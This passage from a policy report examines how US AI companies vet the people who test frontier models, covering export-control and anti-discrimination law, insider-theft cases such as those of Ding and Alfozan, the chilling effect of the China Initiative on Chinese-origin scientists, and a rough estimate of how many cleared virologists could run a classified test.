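| "US citizens and green-card holders only", for the same reason | Unlawful, because it leaves out refugees and people with asylum |
| "Applicants must be US persons or able to obtain any export licence the work needs" | Lawful, if the notice defines "US person" correctly |
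| "Applicants must be able to obtain the Top Secret clearance that our government contract requires" | Lawful, if the contract does require it for this post |
| "Applicants must already hold a clearance", for wholly unclassified testing | Risky, because it excludes almost all non-citizens and no law requires it |

Asking for the wrong documents can also be unlawful. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department found that it had required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. The company had combined its export-control check with the check that every American employer makes on a new employee's right to work. The department advises employers to keep the two checks separate.

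An AI company can avoid most of this trouble by first asking every candidate whether she belongs to any of the groups that count as US persons, without asking which one. If she does, any foreign citizenship she holds makes no difference under export law. The company needs to ask about her present and past citizenships only if she answers no.

An employer hiring a foreign evaluator on an H-1B work visa must also certify on Form I-129 either that it needs no licence to release controlled technology to her or that it will get one before doing so. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, Upadhyay (2026) warns employers against treating this as a routine checkbox. An AI company may have to sign the form long before it has trained the model she will test, so it can only guess what controlled know-how the model might give her.

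The penalties give employers a reason to exclude too many people. Upadhyay puts the civil fine for an export violation at roughly $374,000 or more under the EAR and over $1.2 million under ITAR, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. By contrast, Honda Aircraft paid less than $1,800 for each unlawful job notice. Enforcement against employers who exclude too many people may also have weakened. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, then dropped the case in 2025.

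### What the companies do

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" posts that monitor its own staff. Constantin (2026) reports this in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, citing a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, previously spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. These are security jobs, so they aren't evidence that the companies prefer former intelligence officers as evaluators. But people trained to look for spies will probably influence who joins a sensitive testing team, and they may treat foreign ties with suspicion, as the clearance system does.

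Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its stock-market filing, it wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. A nationality rule does little to stop such applicants, since someone who invents an identity can claim to be American. Anthropic also warned that hostile states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A check at hiring can't detect this, so the company has to keep monitoring staff throughout their employment.

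Companies also limit what staff can access after they are hired. OpenAI has "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it said that access to model weights required authorisation from two people and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them.

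Limits on model weights, such as Anthropic's, let a company match its vetting to each person's work. A red-teamer who only types prompts can't copy the weights, so she needs less scrutiny than an engineer who can. But she may still produce dangerous transcripts, and those limits wouldn't stop her from photographing one.

A company that submits its models to classified government tests needs a few employees with security clearances who can read the results and, as far as secrecy allows, tell the engineers what to fix. It has much less reason to require a clearance from someone who writes unclassified biology questions.

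### Evidence of theft by employees

The clearest proven case in AI involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four charges of trade-secret theft against him in March 2024. Prosecutors said he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. They also said a colleague had scanned his badge at the office to make him appear present. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

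Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to the indictment, started taking files about three years later, so even a perfect background check when he was hired might have found nothing. Monitoring eventually detected some of his uploads, and Google confronted him in December 2023, but most of the files had already gone.

In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the indictment of three engineers accused of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors say the engineers moved confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran. The three may successfully contest the charges.

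The OpenAI case of October 2026 is also unproven. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company's staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications. They say he had no authority to attend meetings in that room, which executives also used for briefings with government officials.

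According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the complaint alleges that Alfozan used an internal tool to ask where executives met, and that someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build and hide a recorder. Security staff also reportedly found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended. Prosecutors later alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports his lawyer's reply that Alfozan had an American citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November.

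Prosecutors have not charged him with spying. In mid-November they said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have had such material for ordinary reasons, so finding it on his computer doesn't prove theft. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

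Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, but the next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

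A ban on foreign persons would not have excluded the former OpenAI engineer Alfozan, even if the accusations against him are true. His lawyers say he has held a green card since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. That would make him a US person, allowed to read the same export-controlled material as a US citizen. Such a ban would not have excluded Ahmad Abouammo either, an American citizen and former Twitter employee whom a court convicted in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

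These cases justify checking staff and monitoring what they do with sensitive files. They are far too few to show how often employees steal or whether foreign employees do so more often. None involves an evaluator accused of taking test questions, transcripts or answer keys.

### Government help under Memorandum 11

An AI company can call former employers and search court records, but it can't look up whether an intelligence agency already suspects an applicant. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, could let companies benefit somewhat from that information. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by the lawyers Khawam and Schnabel, the memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting."

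Vetting is a small part of a military policy. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes what is evidently the same policy, a directive signed on 5 June whose main aim is to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence staff.

The lawyers Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. This might also solve a problem with California's background-check rules. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence,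 because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel would accept a narrow federal law overriding the rules for a few sensitive AI jobs.

However, the candidate's right to see the report also protects her from mistakes. An intelligence agency might confuse her with someone of the same name, or give too much weight to a conference she attended in Beijing. A contractor's employee whom the government plans to refuse a clearance gets its reasons and a hearing. An evaluator whom a company rejects on a secret recommendation might get neither, so any scheme that uses secret recommendations needs to let candidates appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

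Following government advice wouldn't necessarily protect an AI company from a discrimination claim. Section 1324b excuses a citizenship restriction that the law requires, but an agency's recommendation isn't a legal requirement. If an agency advised against hiring a refugee simply because she wasn't a citizen, the company would take a legal risk by following the advice.

### Checking contacts instead of nationality

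Khawam and Schnabel want companies to base vetting on how much harm a person's access could cause. For most staff, a check of immigration status and government watch lists would be enough. People who query unreleased models or run biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber tests would get a closer review of their foreign ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest checks. For these jobs, companies could use a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and the government's security clearance guidelines.

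The closer review would look for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there, continuing business interests or contact with their agents or citizens. The lawyers take this test from section 126.18 of ITAR, which covers foreign organisations that already have permission to hold American military data. An American AI company can therefore borrow the questions, but foreign staff who pass would still need the usual authorisation.

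Companies would put these checks into a technology control plan, alongside the logging of prompts. Checking contacts is better than excluding people by passport, and it might have found the sort of foreign relationship alleged in the OpenAI case. It would still affect some staff more than others. A Chinese-born engineer who calls her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens and her colleague from Ohio has none, but that difference doesn't show whether either would steal anything. Reviewers would have to distinguish ordinary family contact from government pressure.

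The proposal also helps foreign engineers more than foreign evaluators. Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, and a company often can't tell in advance whether a model's answer will contain military data. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies will probably have to keep Chinese nationals without green cards away from some tests designed to draw out weapons information. These employees could still train the model and test its other abilities.

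### A ban on foreign employees

According to Just Security, The Information reported that Trump administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. Ten days after the President signed that order, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had much the same effect for two models.

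A formal ban on foreign persons would remove the employer's legal dilemma, because a company may exclude people when the law requires it. But the company could lose important members of its testing team. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens or green-card holders, whom the ban wouldn't affect, so the figure overstates the immediate loss.

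The strongest argument for a ban is that companies can't reliably tell which foreign employees a hostile government might pressure by threatening their families. But that government can also threaten the relatives of naturalised Americans, whom the ban wouldn't cover. Closer checks on the few people with the deepest access would address both cases.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026) that the US government must treat AI company security as a national-security responsibility instead of a private business decision. There is a good case for this, since a stolen model could harm people far outside the company that lost it. The effect on evaluators would depend heavily on which existing system officials copied. Most foreign evaluators would lose access under the clearance system, but most could stay under the select-agent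 check, which has a short public list of exclusions and a right of appeal.

### Who would vet embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could need the same access as employees, which would pose a similar risk of theft, so someone has to decide whether to trust them.

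AI companies are the obvious candidates to vet evaluators because they already run background checks and control access. But a company that can reject an evaluator on undisclosed security grounds can also reject a critic. It might do this without meaning to be dishonest, since a security officer will naturally feel safer with a former colleague than with an academic who has spent years criticizing the company.

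The evaluators' own organisations could do the vetting instead. They have more reason than the AI company to pick independent people, and they would usually be the employers responsible under discrimination law. But a small non-profit has no access to intelligence files and probably little experience of detecting spies. The AI company would also remain responsible for any controlled information it released to a foreign evaluator, so it couldn't rely on the non-profit's word about that person's nationality.

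Government agencies have the best information, but their involvement could make the evaluators less independent. An administration that wanted a model released quickly, or delayed, could influence the result by deciding who was trustworthy enough to examine it. Requiring security clearances would exclude almost all foreigners and many Americans who couldn't get cleared in time.

In a workable arrangement, the evaluators' organisation would choose the person, the company would check identity and export status, and a government agency could report specific security concerns under Memorandum 11. The company could refuse someone only on grounds published beforehand, and an independent reviewer with access to the evidence would settle disputes. For most testing, the company could check evaluators the way it checks its own staff with the same access.

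The companies would also have to limit their monitoring of embedded evaluators. Logging every prompt helps detect theft and satisfy export law, but it also lets managers see which weaknesses an evaluator is investigating before she reports them. A company could keep the logs in a separate system that its security staff open only after an alert, and record each access so that the evaluator's organisation can inspect it.

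## Research-security policy and scientists of Chinese origin

Even a company that vets applicants fairly can miss the best evaluator if she never applies. Suppose a virologist born in China has become a US citizen and teaches at an American university. She may read any export-controlled transcript and could probably get a clearance. A colleague invites her to join a federally funded project that tests what AI models know about pathogens. She would have to list all her foreign affiliations and funding on the grant forms, and she has worked with a laboratory in Shanghai for fifteen years. If she forgets something, an investigator may call the omission a lie. She thinks this is unlikely, but she could lose her laboratory if it happened, so she declines and works on something less interesting.

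Scientists may give up a topic, a grant, a foreign co-author or an employer because they expect suspicion, even if nobody has barred them and no agency will record a refusal. Social scientists call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what people would have done in a friendlier climate.

### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage, including at universities. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that prosecutors brought 77 cases under the initiative. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. Most of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, not stolen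 secrets.

Several of these cases failed. FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but the trial judge threw out most of the verdict and an appeals court overturned the rest in 2024.

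Sternstein (2026) exaggerates in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* by writing that prosecutors dropped nearly all the charges against ethnic Chinese scientists. Song Guo Zheng, an immunology researcher at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to making false statements and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. A jury also convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his ties to China.

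The academic cases produced little evidence of espionage. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) says investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, was arguing for the initiative's abolition, but the charges support his claim because most were about paperwork.

The Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" on 23 February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. The acquittals offer little reassurance to a scientist choosing her next project, because Gang Chen lost a year and his research group without going to trial.

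### Attempts to bring it back

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the China Initiative's policies. Lawmakers removed the instructions in January 2026 after 82 groups supported a letter opposing them, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026).

Some lawyers say the China Initiative has returned, though not under that name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that scrutiny of researchers with links to China had risen sharply, but that most investigations had not led to charges (NextShark, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Another lawyer on the panel said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which attracts less attention than a trial.

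The recent criminal cases mostly concern biological materials. Federal officers detained Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, at a Chicago airport in November 2025 and accused him of smuggling samples of *E. coli*. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April and was deported. A Taiwanese summary of American press reports, 聯合新聞網's *美重啟中國計畫？* ("Is the US restarting the China Initiative?"), counts four Chinese researchers who were convicted and deported. One case involved a wheat fungus that prosecutors called a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism. Plant scientists replied that the strain was already widespread in America.

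Roger Innes, the biologist who ran Xiang's laboratory, had written expert testimony that the fungus was ordinary research material. In May 2026 unidentified officers sealed his laboratory, which also disrupted the work of 40 to 50 scientists nearby. The university said the Agriculture Department had asked for the closure, but the department denied it. Innes calls the closure retaliation, but nobody has established who ordered it or why. Prosecutors say strict enforcement protects American farming and security.

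The claim that these cases are part of a coordinated programme comes mainly from defence lawyers and advocates. The cases don't prove it, and there seems to be no public count of investigations. The Justice Department also loosened enforcement in one respect in February 2025, when a memorandum limited prosecutions under two foreign-agent laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage (Bowman and Ginsburg, 2026, *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime*). But a young microbiologist on a temporary visa is more likely to hear about the deportations than about the memorandum.

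### What 1,304 scientists said

Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending, and published the final version of their paper in 2023. Of the 1,304 respondents, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% had considered not applying for more.

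The most common reason this group gave for avoiding grants was fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form (84%), and 66% also cited suspicion over Chinese collaborators. Of those who answered a question about university policy, 80% said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and 3.4% said it still did.

The sample was not random. An advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest distributed the survey with the help of professional associations, and nobody knows how many people ignored it. Those who felt wronged had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues say that this self-selection and the respondents' knowledge of the survey's purpose probably exaggerated the results. The widely quoted figure of 72% who did not feel safe combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure.

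Two other surveys from 2021 had broadly similar results. In one, conducted at five universities with a 32% response rate, 59% felt unsafe and 28% had considered avoiding federal grants. The fear was therefore probably real and common, although its exact extent is uncertain. None of the surveys can show how many people acted on it. People can consider moving abroad without doing so, and 89% of Xie's respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

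### How many left

Xie and colleagues used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States and later published only from abroad. They found 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?* from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621, with a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. In 2021, about two-thirds of those leaving went to China.

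It is much harder to say how many left because of the Initiative. China was offering large research budgets, prestige and good salaries throughout this period, and departures were already rising. The preprint's yearly table counts only moves to China, which rose from 715 in 2015 to 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. They grew by about 49% in the three years before the Initiative took hold and 40% in the three years after. More than half of the later increase came in 2021, during the pandemic. Departures to all countries rose faster, but according to Chemistry World, Xie and colleagues wrote only that this coincided with the Initiative.

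Newer figures extend the trend by a year. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites a Stanford study that counted 1,409 ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from all other countries in 2022, up from 31 in 2004. The data end well before the 2025 and 2026 prosecutions, so their effect is still unknown.

### Research output after the NIH investigations

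In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign money and influence. By July 2021 the resulting investigations had covered at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the disclosed cases involved China.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of senior life scientists in America. The first group, 35,140 people, had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The second, 78,086 people, had foreign co-authors but none in China. The study measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018, which removes any difference that was constant over time.

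Scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to their biomedical work fell by about 10%. The effect was no larger at universities whose investigations had become public, which suggests that scientists were not reacting only to investigations at their own universities. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years.

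The pandemic is the main difficulty, because the method removes its effect only if the pandemic hit both groups equally, and China's long border closures may have hurt people with Chinese partners more. However, the gap started to narrow in 2019, before the pandemic, and narrowed most in fields that relied heavily on NIH money or Chinese collaboration. This supports the political explanation but doesn't show how much of the later decline had political causes.

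A drop in citations is also ambiguous, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, because the research may have become worse or other scientists may have become less willing to cite it. Scientists in China may be among those less willing, since Flynn and colleagues found that they cited American work less after 2016.

The pattern across fields is concerning for biological testing because medical microbiology, one of the fields where an AI company would look for an evaluator, is among the most dependent on NIH funding. According to *Pandora's Box*, the next NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government action against China had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

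### Students who went elsewhere

Flynn and colleagues studied people earlier in their careers. They used public CVs to assemble records of 129,223 students who began doctorates in science or engineering between 2008 and 2019, and used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enrol in the United States than expected from a comparison with other students. Those who graduated there became 4% less likely to take their first job in the country. The fall in enrolment was larger among students from top universities. By a rough calculation, about 5,760 Chinese students who would have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not.

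The data stop in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain the result. Chinese research funding does not convincingly explain the enrolment figures either, since the missing students mostly went to other English-speaking countries instead of staying in China. Some of them may now be available to testing bodies in Britain or Canada.

The 2025 revision of the same working paper estimates that ethnically Chinese researchers in America became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing. These figures deserve less confidence because the estimate seems sensitive to the choice of method. The 2024 version put the fall in productivity at up to 6% (Fortune, 2024).

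The study cannot isolate the effect of the China Initiative, because the declines began two years before it. Flynn and colleagues treat policy, political speeches and public hostility as one cause. They argue that fear caused much of the decline, since the effects reached Chinese Americans and people without professional ties to China, and enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states. The inference is reasonable, but hostility is hard to separate from everything else that changed in 2016. People who post full CVs online are also more successful than average, so the results may not apply to all students.

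### Does the same thing happen in AI testing?

No published study seems to have measured how many people of Chinese origin avoid AI safety work or weapons-related testing because they expect suspicion. The survey by Xie and colleagues excluded people in industry, where much of this testing takes place.

The nearest evidence concerns prominent AI researchers in general. Times Higher Education reports on a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. There was therefore no mass departure at the top of the field, but these figures would count a researcher as retained even if she refused every project involving the government, and so was unavailable to a testing team that works with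 it.

In one documented case, an employer's own politics contributed to a scientist's decision to leave. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who worked on Anthropic's models, left in 2025 for Google DeepMind. He wrote on his website that Anthropic's "anti-China statements" made up about 40% of his reason for leaving, though he believed most of his colleagues would disagree with such statements. Google DeepMind also builds frontier models, so he remained in the American AI industry, and his job at Anthropic was not weapons testing. One case does not show how often this happens.

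The effect may be stronger in testing AI for weapons capabilities than in most science, because the work involves pathogens or hacking, often brings in the government, and may require people to report their foreign contacts. Xie and colleagues found more fear of conducting research among life scientists, engineers and computer scientists than among mathematicians and physical scientists. But company jobs don't depend on federal grants, and company lawyers handle much of the paperwork. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, who found that skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies responded to the tensions by working harder. The effect is therefore probably larger for university scientists whom testers want to consult than for people already employed at AI companies.

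Finding out more would not be hard. Testing bodies could record how often experts turn down invitations and let them give their reasons anonymously. Researchers could also run a survey that describes the same evaluation project to all participating scientists but mentions government involvement to only half, then compare how many in each group would accept.

### The case for security checks

Fear of espionage has a real basis. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, recruited aviation experts by inviting them to give paid talks at Chinese universities. A jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring to steal trade secrets, and he received 20 years in prison. His invitations would have looked to a guest much like ordinary academic ones, which is why investigators take an interest in foreign talks and payments.

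Recruiters also use the internet. *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that posed as consulting firms and offered paid research to people with national-security expertise. Prosecutors allege that the sites were linked to China. An evaluator who knows how to bypass a model's safeguards would be an attractive target, and the Google theft case shows that employees do steal AI secrets.

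All of this justifies asking evaluators about outside income, second jobs and unusual approaches, but it gives much less support to suspicion based on descent. The websites targeted people with useful knowledge, including current and former federal employees, and few foreigners hold federal jobs. A security office that focused on Chinese surnames could easily miss a former official with debts and a well-paying new consulting client.

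### Citizenship, ties and ancestry

Public debate often treats all of these policies as "rules about China", but they use three different tests.

| Basis of the rule | Example | Legal position | How a person can change her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship or immigration status | A foreign employee needs a licence to read a military transcript | Lawful where a statute, regulation or order requires it | Get a green card or become a citizen |
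| Institutional ties | The Pentagon reviews a grant applicant's foreign funding and posts | Generally lawful if officials apply it to everyone | End the tie, or sometimes just disclose it |
| Ancestry | An investigator opens a case because of a Chinese surname | Almost always unlawful | She can't |

Citizenship rules are a poor guide to who might steal secrets, but applicants can at least find out in advance where they stand.

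Rules on ties target the actual risk more closely, but they can harm a much wider group. In the study by Jia and colleagues, more than 70% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were not of Asian descent. Citations to these scientists fell by about as much as citations to their Asian colleagues, although Asian scientists lost more on work funded by the NIH or by China. A badly designed rule on ties can therefore discourage any virologist with an international career.

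The law is strictest about distinctions based on ancestry. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits the federal government, and civil-rights law limits employers and universities that take federal money. But officials can still apply a neutral rule about foreign ties mainly to people of one origin. A defendant who claims this must usually show that prosecutors did not charge people of another race in similar circumstances, and few can get that evidence. The results from Flynn and colleagues suggest that the harm doesn't depend on whether selective enforcement can be proved, since Chinese Americans without ties to China seem to have been affected too.

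How officials carry out the checks therefore matters as much as the written rule. Under the Pentagon's rules, officials may not deny an American researcher a grant only for publishing with a scientist in China. They must look at each applicant's funding and affiliations. But Sternstein reports that an inspector general found only two staff members overseeing the vetting of 27,000 awards, and that the Pentagon now plans to use automated screening. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that investigates clearance applicants, told her that such tools are useful for finding patterns but that people must judge context and intent. A program could easily flag a professor who writes openly about AI safety with colleagues in Beijing and miss a concealed contract.

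A testing body that wants these scientists should publish the exact ties that would disqualify someone and tell applicants about them before they apply. It could also let people correct honest omissions without penalty, since fear of paperwork was the most common reason in the survey for avoiding federal grants. This would reduce security only slightly, because a spy is unlikely to volunteer a correction.

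## How many experts remain after each requirement

There seems to be no public count of the people who could test an AI model for weapons-related abilities at short notice. A rough estimate is still useful, because it shows which requirements remove the most people. The calculation starts with the number of experts in a field who live in the United States and multiplies it by four shares:

N = E × c × k × w × t

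E is the number of experts, c is the share who meet the citizenship rule, k is the share who could pass vetting, w is the share who would take the work, and t is the share who could start in time. N is the number of experts left.

### When the factors are related

The formula gives the right answer only if each share is measured among the people who remain after the previous step. Published figures usually cover a whole workforce, so multiplying them assumes that the factors are unrelated, which is often false.

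Around 2012, US intelligence officials told Congress that people with rare skills "often have significant foreign associations" that may take longer to investigate, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The officials were talking about language skills, but specialists in rare viruses probably also have collaborators abroad, since many outbreaks happen there.

Suppose that 20 of 100 American virologists know the virus family that a test covers. Half of the 100 have close foreign collaborators, and 40% of that half could get a clearance in time, compared with 80% of the others. That is 60% of the 100 overall, and applying this rate to the 20 specialists gives 12 suitable people. But if 16 of the 20 have close foreign collaborators, only about 10 could get a clearance in time (16 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.8 = 9.6).

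Multiplication can also give too low a figure. Suppose that 90 of 100 experts could pass vetting, 30 would take the work, and only the 10 who already hold clearances could start within a month. The formula gives 100 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about three people. But people who hold clearances have usually chosen this kind of work before. If eight of the ten would accept, eight experts remain.

In nuclear weapon design, the factors overlap almost completely. Much of the knowledge is secret, so nearly every American expert has held a clearance. Multiplying by both c and k would therefore count the same restriction twice.

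### Citizenship by field

The best public figures on citizenship cover new graduates. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, surveys people who earn research doctorates at American universities. The 2024 figures below come from its *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*. The percentages leave out graduates who did not report their citizenship.

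| Field | Doctorates | Citizens and green-card holders | Temporary visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 91 | 75% | 25% |
| Microbiology and immunology, including virology | 1,092 | 82% | 18% |
| Chemistry | 2,738 | 62% | 38% |
| Nuclear engineering | 157 | 66% | 34% |
| Computer science | 1,772 | 39% | 61% |
| Artificial intelligence | 295 | 34% | 66% |

US citizens and green-card holders earned 62% of all science and engineering doctorates, according to NCSES. A rule that allowed only US persons would exclude about a quarter of new virologists but two-thirds of new AI specialists.

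The figures combine citizens and green-card holders, so they fit export law better than the clearance rules, which normally require citizenship. If five of the 68 virologists in this combined group held green cards, the share of citizens would be 69% instead of 75%.

New graduates also differ from the whole workforce, partly because many foreign graduates stay in the United States. *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* (Jauregui-Volpe) reports that of the 44,450 people on temporary visas who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 (73%) were living in the United States in 2023. Some have presumably become citizens since graduating, but the figures don't show how many.

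More than half of science postdocs in American laboratories are neither citizens nor green-card holders, according to FASEB (2025), a federation of American biology societies. Postdocs are early-career researchers who do much of the laboratory work, so a testing team that needs someone with recent laboratory experience will find fewer citizens than one that recruits senior professors.

The figures for working AI researchers are less useful because there seems to be no public survey of their citizenship. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's estimate of about 70% is the share of leading researchers born or educated abroad, regardless of their current status. The 66% in the table measures immigration status, but only for one year's AI doctoral graduates, and many people who test models have no doctorate in AI.

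### How many people hold clearances

The latest government-wide count seems to date from 1 October 2019. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) gives 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information, of whom about 2.95 million had access at the time. At Top Secret level, 1,384,060 people were eligible, including 497,271 contractors. The table of clearance holders in the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* still uses 2019 figures.

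Newer figures exist only for the Defense Department. ClearanceJobs puts the number of eligible people at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal year 2026, of whom 2.2–2.4 million had access. That total is more than a million higher than the 2019 figure, but the two figures cover different people, so the difference does not measure growth in the cleared workforce. The Performance Accountability Council, which publishes the newer series, counts people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, and leaves out four intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

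None of these counts lists people by profession, so nobody outside government can look up the number of cleared virologists.

### A virologist for a classified test

Suppose a government team has 30 days to test a model with classified questions about viruses and needs a virologist with a TS/SCI clearance. If American universities had awarded 91 virology doctorates every year for 30 years, about 2,700 people would hold the degree, and perhaps 2,000 of them would still work on viruses in the United States.

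This estimate could be too low, because many virologists have degrees in microbiology or immunology, or trained abroad. It could also be too high, because the test may require recent experience growing dangerous viruses. Only about 8,900 people had active approval to handle select agents in 2024, and many of them work with bacteria or toxins. The total may also be falling because Chinese-origin scientists are leaving.

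Every figure in the table is an assumption. The last column gives the data behind it, if there are any.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Data behind the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: virologists in the US | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 91 virology doctorates in 2024 |
| c: US citizens | 55% | 65% | 80% | 75% of new virologists, including green-card holders |
| k: could pass vetting | 70% | 85% | 95% | 98% of contractor cases end favourably; the NSA refused 8% in about 2012 |
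| w: would take the work | 5% | 15% | 40% | None |
| t: could start in time | 2% | 5% | 15% | No count by profession; a new Top Secret clearance takes about 146 days |
| **N: people left** | **0.4** | **8** | **180** | |

The central value of k is below the official success rate because that rate leaves out people who never apply.

Our figure for w is little more than a guess. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid vetting, but gives no number. A university virologist would also have to leave her laboratory for a month to do work she could not publish.

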